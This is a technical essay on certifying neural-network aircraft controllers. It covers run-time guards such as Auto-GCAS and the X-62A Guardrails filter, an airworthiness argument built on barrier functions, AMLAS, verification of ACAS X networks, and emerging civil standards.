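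Frequent interventions cause trouble even if every one succeeds. Hook and colleagues report tests on a small drone whose autopilot received deliberately unreliable position data. A monitor handed control to a human pilot when it detected an implausible jump in position. It tripped several times on each flight, and the handovers became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. The 2017 edition of F3269 advises treating repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly.

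### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Auto-GCAS, the F-16's automatic pull-up system, is a Simplex guard with a human pilot as the complex controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his jet dropped from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto-GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

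The system repeatedly predicts the path of that manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. Its designers ranked their requirements in an order that Hobbs and colleagues admit may seem counter-intuitive:

1. Do no harm. The system must not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a supporting system has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it.
2. Do not impede the pilot. It must not activate during a landing, and the pilot can turn it off.
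3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Collision avoidance comes last because, if a navigation sensor failed, the system could act on a false attitude reading, roll a healthy jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

To define an unnecessary activation, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They concluded that a recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The jet descending at 100 metres per second covers another 150 metres in that time, so the guard should wait until the jet is below 328 metres. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

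Development testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. That record is strong but far too short to demonstrate a failure probability of one in a million. According to the latest count on AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Before the system reached the F-16 fleet, DefenceTalk had reported a projection that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life. These saves show that the system works in real emergencies, but p also depends on how many aircraft hit the ground despite it.

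Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. If both figures are right, it could prevent almost three-quarters of the deaths. Most of the others have causes it was not designed to address, such as collisions between aircraft.

The version on the F-35, introduced in 2019, relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL. Such a system can't avoid a new mast that is missing from the database, and an error in the aircraft's position makes its calculation of where the terrain is relative to the aircraft wrong. If a learned controller used the same position data to fly low, a GPS fault could give both the controller and the avoidance system the wrong position.

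Adding protection against other aircraft creates conflicts with ground avoidance, because pulling up from a hill may lead into another jet. AFRL and its partners have developed a combined system that, when avoiding another aircraft, rejects any maneuver that would hit the ground. NASA instead tested separate monitors on small drones. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes logic that deals first with the danger that has the worst consequences. Separate monitors are easier to verify one at a time, but the aircraft may have to break a lesser limit, such as an airspace boundary, to avoid the ground.

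### Guardrails on the X-62A

The Guardrails software that held the X-62A above 18,700 feet combines the backup-trajectory test with a gradual correction. It calculates the smallest margin that the aircraft would have during the backup turn, and uses this to weight the pilot's command against the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,h)}$$

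Far from a limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. When the margin is zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how quickly control passes from the pilot to the backup. If β were 0.01 per foot, the backup would have less than 1% of the control at a margin of 500 feet and half at 69 feet. This method doesn't need the derivatives in the barrier condition, which take a lot of computation for a model with eight state variables.

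The 14 test points, flown on five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, covered load factor, altitude, a boundary on the map and combinations of these. In one combined test, the pilot flew towards the boundary while descending towards the altitude floor. The software banked the jet to 75 degrees to fly along the boundary and resisted the pilot's attempts to roll towards it. The pilot turned away, came back for a second attempt and then pulled up hard at the floor. The software allowed the pull-up but capped the commanded load factor at 4 g.

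Singletary and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the limits held throughout, apart from the small overshoots in measured load factor. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The results are good evidence that the method can run on a fighter's computers and withstand a pilot's attempts to defeat it.

The flights also exposed weaknesses. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the jet bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more control would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less. The software also began to intervene well above the floor. The jet lost speed rapidly during some tests, and Guardrails did not control speed. A guard that protects altitude could therefore, in principle, bring an aircraft closer to a stall. Singletary and colleagues suggest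 adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

A human pilot flew every test, so the flights do not show how the software would handle an AI agent. The mathematics applies equally to both, provided that the commands meet its smoothness conditions. But an agent could reach attitudes outside those assumed for the backup turn, or learn during training to rely on the guard and so trigger it far more often than a pilot would.

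### What a guard cannot cover

Engineers must define a guard's safe set in terms of things the aircraft can measure, such as altitude, speed and distance from a tanker. They cannot define hostility this way, because another aircraft's position and speed do not establish who is flying it. A guard can therefore stop an agent from colliding with a friendly jet but not from mistaking it for an enemy. The assurance case needs other evidence that the agent can identify hostile aircraft correctly, or a person to make that decision.

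Some situations have a clear limit but no safe backup. A fixed-wing jet can't stop and hover as a helicopter often can. A jet landing with fuel for only one approach can't safely circle, and a jet whose engine has stopped at low altitude may have no manoeuvre that saves it. Under the coverage rule in F3269, the network should not operate in these situations. Designers then have to make the earlier decision safe, for example by requiring a fuel check before the approach.

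False interventions can also cause accidents. An unnecessary pull-up at high altitude wastes a few seconds, but the same manoeuvre in close formation could cause a collision with the aircraft above. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto-GCAS with lift doors, which can reopen many times without need and do little harm. Making a guard less sensitive reduces false interventions but makes it miss more real dangers. An air force has to choose the balance separately for each flight phase, and the hazard analysis should include the guard's own manoeuvres as hazards.

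In combat, a guard that works as designed may increase the total risk to the aircraft. Suppose a missile has a 20% chance of hitting a jet that stays above the guard's normal minimum altitude. If the jet dives behind a ridge, the chance falls to 5%, but there is a 1% chance that it hits the ground. The dive cuts the total risk from 20% to about 6%, but a guard that considers only terrain would block it.

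Auto-GCAS leaves this choice to the pilot, who can select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying or turn the system off. An uncrewed jet has no pilot to do so, and a remote operator may be too slow. Letting the learned controller relax the guard would defeat the purpose, because the proof would no longer hold for every command the controller might send. A second, lower floor with a smaller buffer and its own proof would be better. An operator could authorise it before the jet entered a defended area, and conventional software could then select it when a missile warning sensor detected a launch. The sensor and that software would become part of the guard, and a false warning would put the jet closer to the ground for no benefit.

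## A worked argument: a neural network controller under US military criteria

A programme office that puts a guard around a neural network still has to show that the aircraft meets MIL-HDBK-516C. The committee that wrote the handbook did not foresee filters that alter a controller's commands, and the US Air Force's 2022 advisory on AI left programme offices to work out suitable criteria with their specialists. In 2023, Rowanhill and colleagues worked out one detailed answer for a neural network behind a filter that uses control barrier functions. They identified criteria that such a network could not meet in the usual way and wrote an assurance argument to support those criteria instead.

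### The reasoning with and without a guard

The usual reasoning has two premises:

$$C_v \land V_v \;\therefore_I\; V_p$$

C_v stands for the verified properties of the controller, and V_v for those of the vehicle. V_p stands for the properties that make the aircraft safe and airworthy, such as keeping clear of other aircraft. The sign ∴ means "therefore", and the I marks the step as inductive rather than deductive. In an airworthiness review, the handbook's criteria supply the premises. The handbook does not explain why meeting the criteria is enough, much as DO-178C leaves its reasoning implicit.

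The difficulty lies in C_v. The handbook assumes a controller such as a PID loop, which engineers can check directly against the aircraft as a set of simple linear functions. They can't yet do this for a complex neural network. With a guard, the reasoning becomes

$$C'_v \land R_v \land V'_v \;\therefore_I\; V_p$$

where R_v stands for the verified properties of the guard, and the primes mark controller and vehicle properties that should be easier to verify.

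How much the guard simplifies the argument depends on which hazards it covers. If the filter stopped every dangerous command, C'_v might shrink to little more than "the network sends one command per cycle, in the right units". For every hazard the filter does not cover, engineers have to verify another property of the network or add another guard. V'_v may be no simpler, because the filter relies on a mathematical model of the aircraft and someone has to show that the model is accurate.

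### Two criteria that needed an argument

Rowanhill and colleagues went through the criteria relevant to autonomous control in sections 14 (system safety) and 15 (computers and software) of the handbook. For each one, they asked whether the handbook's own method of compliance would be sufficient and practicable for a network that is complex or continues to learn in flight. They found two criteria for which it would not be, and kept the handbook's method for the others.

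Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate the software to ensure that it does not contribute to hazardous events. To verify a neural network directly, they would have to check its commands in every state of the aircraft. Suppose the network receives 10 measurements and engineers divide the range of each into 100 steps. That gives $10^{20}$ combinations, and a computer that checked a million per second would need more than three million years. It would still miss any sudden change in the network's output between two steps.

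Criterion 15.2.3, on integration methodology, requires a plan for verifying every function of the system processing architecture, the computers and software that together control the aircraft. Those functions include the network's, so engineers face the same problem.

The paper claims only partial satisfaction of 14.3.3, because the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. It lists no limitation for 15.2.3, which seems too generous. The argument addresses one main requirement, that the system keep the aircraft within its safety constraints. But the network must also perform a task, such as joining a formation, and it could fail at that task on every flight without violating a constraint. The verification plan therefore needs separate evidence that the network can perform its task.

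### From the top claim to the evidence

The top claim is that the network and filter together control the aircraft safely even when the network's command is unsafe. Rowanhill and colleagues define a safe command as one that, if carried out correctly, keeps the aircraft within its constraints at that moment and for as long as the system remains in uninterrupted control. The claim therefore does not cover a jammed actuator.

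Simulations of representative scenarios and edge cases give the claim some direct support, but Rowanhill and colleagues do not consider this sufficient. The rest of the support comes from an argument about the filter, which has this structure:

- Every command from the network passes through the filter. The evidence is the design of the architecture, with static analysis to show that signals arrive at the right times.
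- The filter sends the aircraft only commands that satisfy the constraints.
  - The algorithm is sound and fast enough. The evidence is published proofs and the fact that each calculation is a quadratic search problem, a well-understood kind of optimisation.
  - The barrier functions are correct, and the filter can satisfy all of them together. Mathematical analysis supports the second half of this claim, and the first half needs a long argument of its own.
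- The implementation is faithful to the design. The evidence comes from the specification, the functional and safety requirements, and the handbook's normal verification methods.

The proof that the algorithm is sound works by induction. If the aircraft's present state satisfies the barrier functions, the filter can find a command that makes the next state satisfy them too. The induction needs a starting point, so the crew must engage the system in a state that already satisfies the functions. The separation check in the requirements for Have Leash, the hypothetical formation test, serves that purpose.

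To show that a barrier function is correct, engineers need several kinds of evidence:

| What they must show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The safety constraint is the right one | Specification, peer review and sign-off by the authority |
| The models of motion are good enough | Analysis and review, a more detailed simulation, and checks that the simulation is valid |
| The model of wind and other disturbances is good enough | A table of limits, standards and literature, and expert review |
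| They know the control system's states, rates and delays | Documentation |
| The mathematics is right | The derivation, with peer and expert review |
| The aircraft follows commands closely enough | Analysis of tracking models, simulation results and checks that the simulation is valid |
| The function works in normal, extreme and abnormal conditions | Plots of the aircraft's response, analysis and expert review |

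Rowanhill and colleagues put the total for the whole argument at 51 pieces of evidence, but their breakdown by type adds up to 55:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Proofs, equations and mathematical analysis | 11 |
| Analysis of requirements and of what each part assumes and guarantees | 8 |
| Analysis of simulation inputs | 8 |
| Peer and expert review | 6 |
| Simulation results | 5 |
| Static analysis | 3 |
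| Documentation | 3 |
| Analysis of whether models are sufficient | 3 |
| Validation of tools | 2 |
| Analysis of numerical and discrete-time stability | 2 |
| STPA tables | 1 |
| Analysis of computational cost | 1 |
| Performance analysis and testing | 1 |
| Goals left to the implementer | 1 |

The types with more than one item add up to 51, so the stated total may omit the four types that have only one. With either total, about half the evidence is analysis of mathematics, requirements or simulation inputs. Flight testing is not a separate type, although a programme could include it under performance testing.

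### Where the premises could fail

A wrong model of the aircraft can survive a great deal of simulation. For the Guardrails tests on the X-62A, Singletary and colleagues modelled the jet's response to a load-factor command as a first-order lag, which approaches its target without passing it. In that model, a command capped at 4 g can never produce more than 4 g, so a simulation that used the same model would have confirmed the limit every time. The real jet overshot slightly. Suppose its response were like that of a spring with a damping ratio ζ of 0.6. A sudden command to go from 1 g to 4 g would then produce a peak of

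$$4 + 3\,e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}} = 4 + 3 \times 0.095 \approx 4.3\ g$$

Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the command limit, or using a more detailed actuator model and limiting the load factor itself. In this example, capping the command at 3.7 g would keep the peak below 4 g. The more detailed simulation that Rowanhill and colleagues require could reveal the overshoot, but only if its actuator model came from measurements of the real jet.

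For collision avoidance, the filter also needs a model of the other aircraft. In Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the lead pilot flies a planned manoeuvre and deviates from it only within known bounds. If the lead swerves to miss a bird, the proof may no longer apply, even if the model of the wingman is perfect. A test team can brief the lead pilot to fly predictably, but an air force can't expect pilots to do so in combat.

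Bad sensor data undermines the argument differently, because the proof concerns the aircraft's true state and the filter receives only measurements. If the positions of both aircraft are 0.4 seconds old and the gap is closing at 100 feet per second, the real gap is 40 feet smaller than the filter calculates. Designers can allow for a known delay, which is why the argument requires documentation of delays. A fixed margin can't cover a long loss of GPS, because the position error keeps growing. Hobbs and colleagues list GPS loss as a possible cause of both collisions and departures from the permitted airspace.

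Rowanhill and colleagues leave failures and faults to the handbook's standard methods. This is reasonable for a computer that stops, since engineers have long experience with backup hardware. It is less convincing for a sensor that keeps sending plausible but false readings, because the filter would then correctly calculate a command that is safe for the aircraft's reported position but perhaps not for its actual one.

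The algorithm also has to finish on time. If it runs 50 times a second, each missed cycle lets the gap in the previous example close by another 2 feet, so 50 missed cycles in a row let it close by 100 feet. The analysis of computational cost should therefore give an upper limit on the calculation time, not just an average, and engineers should check that limit on the flight computer with all its other programs running. The designers also have to decide what the filter sends if it overruns, because passing on the network's unchecked command would make the claim that every command goes through the filter false.

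Barrier functions that are individually correct can still conflict. If the altitude floor requires an upward acceleration of at least 19.6 m/s² and an aircraft overhead limits it to 10 m/s², no command satisfies both constraints. Rowanhill and colleagues address such conflicts with a mathematical analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all the constraints together. The analysis must cover states in which the aircraft is near several limits at once, and engineers must repeat it whenever they add a constraint.

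Guardrails avoids the problem by combining the limits. It uses the smallest of the margins and counts a state as safe only if a single backup manoeuvre would respect every limit. A level turn can respect a floor, a ceiling and a boundary on the map, because it holds the jet's altitude while turning it away from the boundary. The resulting safe region is smaller, because the method excludes any state from which a different manoeuvre would work but the level turn would not.

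### Hazards outside the filter

Even if all these premises hold, the argument covers only some of the hazards. Rowanhill and colleagues based their architecture on the Have Leash control structure, and the hazard analysis for that test assigns the protections as follows:

| Hazard | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Coming too close to the lead aircraft | Filter, with the safety pilot as backup |
| Coming too close to other traffic | Safety pilot |
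| Coming too close to terrain | Minimum altitude set before the test |
| Losing control | Flight envelope monitor and safety pilot |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | Filter, with the safety pilot as backup |
| Manoeuvring too hard | Flight envelope monitor and safety pilot |

The filter fully addresses one of the four safety hazards and partly addresses another. The envelope monitor is a switching guard that tracks variables such as speed, load factor and angle of attack, and a programme could write a similar argument for it. An uncrewed jet would need something else in place of the safety pilot.

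Hobbs and colleagues rely on the network's training to handle some dangers. For example, the wingman should stay at least 50 feet from the path the lead flew in the past minute, to avoid the lead's jet wash. Flying through the wash quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. The training rewards the network for avoiding the wash, but the filter does not enforce the distance. Avoiding jet wash is therefore part of C'_v, and without a pilot to watch for it, engineers would have to verify that the network avoids it.

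The argument also concerns an abstract architecture, so it need not specify an aircraft's mass, actuators or sensors, although nearly every item of evidence depends on them. It gives a programme a list of evidence to collect and an explanation of why that evidence would be enough. Rowanhill and colleagues expect the evidence to satisfy the two criteria only "to the extent that the arguments are strong", so reviewers still have to judge the argument as well as the evidence.

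They did not have time to analyse other parts of the handbook, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), including section 4 on systems engineering and section 6 on flight technology. Omitting section 6 is serious because that section covers how the aircraft responds to its controls. A jet can stay inside every limit and still fly badly, as the X-62A did when it bounced up and down above its altitude floor. An argument about constraints would not show whether such motion is acceptable.

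### The 2017 argument and later use

The idea of using a safety case for controllers that change in flight is older. In *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, Rushby (2009) observed that conventional standards work well in conservative fields, where experience with earlier systems can inform them. He expected them to work less well where innovation outpaces that experience.

In 2017, Dillsaver, Clark and Zhang applied run-time assurance to the handbook's criteria in *Military Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Air Vehicles with Adaptive Controllers*. Clark had managed *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a three-year Air Force Research Laboratory programme that extended the Simplex switching design to allow several recovery actions. According to Rowanhill and colleagues, the 2017 paper showed that a switching guard could satisfy the criteria for a simple adaptive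 controller, which adjusts its own settings in flight, for instance to compensate for a damaged control surface.

The two designs need different arguments. The case for a switching guard depends heavily on its backup, which can be a conventional controller that the handbook's existing criteria suit well. With a filter, the aircraft may follow a command that neither the network nor a conventional controller would have chosen, so more of the argument rests on the barrier functions. A reviewer used to conventional flight controls would probably find the 2017 approach easier to accept, but the filter interferes less with the network.

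In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that, in a later version of the switching design, checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. Designers could therefore use a more capable backup, but reviewers would have to rely on these checks instead of a familiar, conventionally verified controller.

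*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, and describes ASTM's F3269 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for it. No airworthiness authority appears to have publicly accepted the 2017 or the 2023 argument for a particular aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory helped fund the 2023 work, but the paper says it does not represent the Air Force's official position. Rowanhill and colleagues suggested that future editions of the handbook could adopt such methods, or include them in an annex if the technology remained uncommon. The 2014 edition is still current, so each programme office has to propose the argument to its own reviewers.

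## Evidence about the learned component itself

A guard can enforce an altitude floor because an altimeter measures altitude independently of the network. When the network interprets a camera image, there may be no independent measurement to check its output against. Suppose a network estimates that an aircraft is 2 metres left of the runway centreline when it is actually 5 metres to the right. Both positions are plausible, so a monitor that rejects only impossible values will accept the wrong one.

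Checks that catch only some of a learned component's errors are still useful. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a landing aid in which a network finds the four corners of a runway in an image, and conventional software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The software also checks whether the corners are geometrically consistent and belong to the expected runway. These checks should catch a corner placed in the middle of a field, but they might miss four corners that neatly outline a parallel taxiway.

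Some functions also have no safe backup. A jet that has touched down with too little runway left to take off again must keep steering, and switching off the network that locates the centreline may leave it with nothing to steer by. For such functions, the assurance case needs evidence that the network itself is good enough.

### Where DO-178C stops working

Under DO-178C, developers break down a program's requirements until they are detailed enough to code from, then trace each one to the code and test it. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. At Level A, which applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

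A learned component has no such detailed requirements. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a GE study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. A requirement can state that the system's network must compute the angle between the aircraft and the centreline, but nobody can write out the steps from pixels to angle. About 179,000 simulated images take the place of those steps. If none of the images shows a wet runway, the network's behaviour on wet runways is unspecified, even though nobody decided to leave it out.

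Structural coverage provides little evidence about this network either. The network passes 128 pixel values through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons to produce two numbers. If each neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, as is common, a handful of images might switch every neuron both on and off, and so execute every branch in the code. But 32 neurons have up to $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, combinations of on and off, and each applies a different formula to the pixels.

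For conventional software, tests at both ends of an input range usually provide evidence about behavior in between, because the same rule applies throughout. Such tests don't give that assurance for a neural network. Paul and colleagues list slight noise, tilt or stretching of an image as possible causes of wrong steering data. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis for a future standard, concludes that engineers cannot reliably use the existing standards for AI. DO-178C still suits the code that runs the network's calculations on the flight computer, but the missing evidence is about the weights and the training data.

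### AMLAS, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York designed a method, AMLAS, to supply that evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the current one. AMLAS has six stages, and the developers build part of a safety case at each. It is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service.

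| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system and its surroundings; the hazard analysis |
| 2. Requirements | The measurable requirements for the network capture those safety requirements | Expert review; simulation of a system that meets them |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough | Justification of the data requirements; a log of how the team made the data; checks on the result |
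| 4. Learning | The team chose a suitable type of model and trained it appropriately | A log of design decisions; the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on inputs that the developers never used | Independent tests; mathematical proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | The installed component still meets the safety requirements | Tests of the complete system |

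Paul and colleagues' runway system shows what each stage of AMLAS involves, although they did not use AMLAS. It has a camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to that line. A flight management computer compares the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

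The engineers first work out how large an error the aircraft can tolerate. Suppose they find that it will stay on the runway as long as its estimated position is never off by more than 3 metres for longer than a second. This requirement would be the same whether the estimate came from a network, a radar or a human observer.

**Requirements.** The team then has to turn the 3-metre limit into something it can measure on test images. This can easily go wrong, as the error scores that Paul and colleagues report illustrate. Each score combines the squared errors in distance and angle, and a lower score is better.

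| Test images | Network trained on all conditions | Network trained on morning images |
|---|---|---|
| Overcast | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Morning | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Night | 15.7 | 103.4 |

The first network scores about 6.4 on average over all the test images, so a requirement for an average below 7 would accept a network that does far worse at night. The score also doesn't show how often the position is more than 3 metres wrong. A better requirement would limit how often large errors occur in each condition.

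Paterson and colleagues face a similar problem in their example of a car that must recognise stop signs. They first require it to detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, falsely report a sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. They then replace these requirements with a single one, a minimum average precision score of 0.90, and acknowledge that developers must show that meeting it satisfies the original three.

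The runway images come from a flight simulator and show one runway at Grant County International Airport, seen from a camera on the right wing of a Cessna. They are therefore weak evidence for any other runway, and for the cameras on the nose and left wing. They cover four lighting conditions, but an air force would also need images of snow, worn paint and repaired craters. Their labels should be accurate, because a simulator has the aircraft's exact position. Each lighting condition has about 45,000 training images, yet the results at night are still poor.

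The log of the learning stage has to include the reasons for decisions such as shrinking the images. The network's developers cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, then reduced each image to 128 by 256 grey pixels. They divided this into 128 boxes and replaced each box with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, which made the network small enough for a verification program to analyse. White paint shows up well in the resulting image, but glare would too.

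**Verification.** A separate team tests the network on difficult images that the developers have not seen. Paterson and colleagues suggest adding increasing amounts of simulated fog until the network fails its requirement. If it fails in fog that the operating domain allows, the developers need to get more data, change the requirement or narrow the domain.

**Deployment.** A flight computer may round numbers differently from the computer that trained the network. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) treats the resulting difference as part of an error budget. If the error limit is 3 metres and the trained network's worst test error is 2.8 metres, the installed version may differ from it by at most 0.2 metres on those tests.

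The rest of the system needs the same scrutiny. Paul and colleagues require the flight management computer to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. At 10 cycles a second, this takes one second, during which an aircraft rolling at 60 metres per second with a 3-degree heading error would drift about 3 metres sideways. Without a pilot, something else would then have to steer. If all three networks share a weakness at night, they may agree on the wrong position and trigger no announcement.

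AMLAS does not specify how much evidence is enough at any stage. It is useful here because it exposes gaps that a good overall test score would hide, such as the single runway and the missing cameras.

### What a proof about a network covers

Tests cover only a sample of a network's possible inputs, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range. The best-known aviation examples concern ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that look up their advice in tables of scores. The version for large crewed aircraft tells pilots to climb or descend and is an international standard. The tables take up a lot of memory, so researchers have tried replacing them with neural networks.

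Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. For the vertical system, nine small networks totaling 103 kilobytes replaced a 1.22-gigabyte lookup table and chose the same advice 94.9% of the time. Because the other 5.1% could still include dangerous advice, they tried to prove that the networks would prevent near collisions, defined as separations of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

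Their method works as follows:

1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells, each covering a narrow range of relative altitude, climb rate and time until the aircraft meet.
2. Use a verification program to find every piece of advice that the network could give anywhere in each cell.
3. Calculate every cell that the aircraft could reach one second later if the pilot followed any of that advice.
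4. Repeat until a near collision becomes reachable, or until further steps add no new cells.

The method deliberately overestimates what can happen by assuming that any advice possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. If even this overestimate includes no near collision, the real system is safe, as long as the aircraft moves as assumed. If it does include one, the danger may be real or may come from the overestimate.

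The proof for the vertical system assumed that the other aircraft flew level and that the pilot responded to ordinary advice with an acceleration close to 12.2 feet per second squared. Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed the second assumption.

| Permitted deviation in acceleration (ft/s²) | Smallest vertical separation when the aircraft meet (ft) | Proved safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | Yes |
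| 3 | 200 | Yes |
| 5 | 101 | Yes |
| 6 | 12 | No |

The proof also failed when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. The network could advise a descent, reverse its advice when a late response put the aircraft on the other side of the intruder, and keep reversing. This is a plausible way for the system to fail, though it was not confirmed as a counterexample. Adding a simple rule against a second reversal made the proof succeed again.

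The horizontal result was more fragile. The proof assumed that the protected aircraft flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and that the intruder did not turn. It failed under even slightly looser limits on turning. Networks retrained to give advice earlier remained provably safe when the intruder could turn at up to 0.2 degrees per second, but an airliner in an ordinary turn turns at about 3. The proof also failed with position errors of 5%, and with an intruder as fast as the protected aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that the method can't guarantee safety against an intruder with at least as much control authority as the protected aircraft, because it can chase that aircraft into a near collision. Fighter pilots should expect to meet such intruders, which are unusual in civil airspace.

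Computing time also limits these proofs. The horizontal proof needed 14.8 billion queries and 227 processor-hours for networks with only three inputs. If engineers added the speeds of both aircraft as inputs and divided each into 20 steps, the work would grow 400-fold, to about 91,000 processor-hours, which a large computing centre could manage. But for a network that takes images, dividing the brightness of each of 128 pixels into just two steps would create $2^{128}$ cells, more than any computer could check.

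For images, engineers therefore usually prove local robustness, which means that small changes to one image cannot alter the network's output much. Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even these methods do not yet scale to the networks used in many industrial applications. The runway network of 2026 receives 128 values per image, whereas a high-definition colour frame has more than 6 million. A proof about the small network also does not establish whether the shrunken image still contains the information the aircraft needs.

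### From a safety target to a miss rate

Engineers need to know how well the network must perform, whether they prove a property or test for it. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the required performance for a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. Pilots also look for signs themselves, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure. The system's fault tree allows the sign detector to miss a sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

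The detector examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and issues a warning if it finds the sign in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if it fails on seven or more. If p is the chance of failing on any one image, and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign is

$$P = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

| Failure rate per image | Chance of missing the sign |
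|---|---|
| 20% | about 4 in 1,000 |
| 12.4% | about 2 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 5 in 100,000 |
| 2.8% | about 9 in 1 billion |

Pai sets the limit at 10%, which leaves some margin below the 12.4% that would just meet the target. He calculates that the developers need at least 26,393 independent images to measure the failure rate closely enough. The runway network's test set happens to have 26,396 images, but they all show the same runway, so they are not independent in the way the calculation requires.

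The last row looks suspect because it assumes that the images fail independently. On that assumption, a network that fails on one image in 36 could meet the British limit for a catastrophic hardware failure in a combat aircraft, which is one in 100 million. But at 30 knots, with three seconds for the pilot to react and braking at 6 m/s², an aircraft that can first detect the sign at 85 metres has only about 1.2 seconds to collect its 12 images. Snow that covers the sign in one image will cover it in the others. In the extreme case, where all 12 images succeed or fail together, the chance of missing the sign is 10%, or 500 times the target.

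Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but defends the calculation as a way to set requirements that developers must then verify with realistic, correlated images. That is reasonable only if developers also test the requirement for whole approaches to a sign, because the per-image figure alone could badly mislead them. His derivation also leaves out false warnings, which would matter much more if the system braked automatically.

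The British rule RA 1230 allows no predicted failure probability for software, but Pai argues that a network can have one, because the inputs it gets wrong occur with some frequency:

$$P_{\text{wrong}} = \sum_x q(x)\,e(x)$$

Here q(x) is how often input x occurs, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Once training stops, e(x) is fixed, but the failure rate can still change because q(x) depends on where and how people use the aircraft.

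### Civil standards in late 2026

Civil regulators have not yet settled on a standard for learned software. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has published guidance as concept papers. The second issue covered AI that assists people or works alongside them, and the proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning and systems with greater autonomy.

The main industry standard will be published as ARP6983 by SAE International and as ED-324 by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The two bodies formed a joint committee in 2019 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), and EUROCAE invited public comments on a draft in August 2025 (EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

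The draft describes development as a W, or two Vs in a row. In the first V, the team trains the network and verifies it. In the second, it installs the network on the aircraft's hardware and verifies that the behaviour has not changed. A precise description of the trained network links the two.

Valot and colleagues report that both the draft and EASA's existing guidance cover only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and only failures in the two least serious classes, Minor and Major. The agents that flew the X-62A fall outside the draft because they learned by reinforcement. The runway system would also fall outside it, because its failure could be catastrophic. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, but it will analyse the gaps rather than set requirements.

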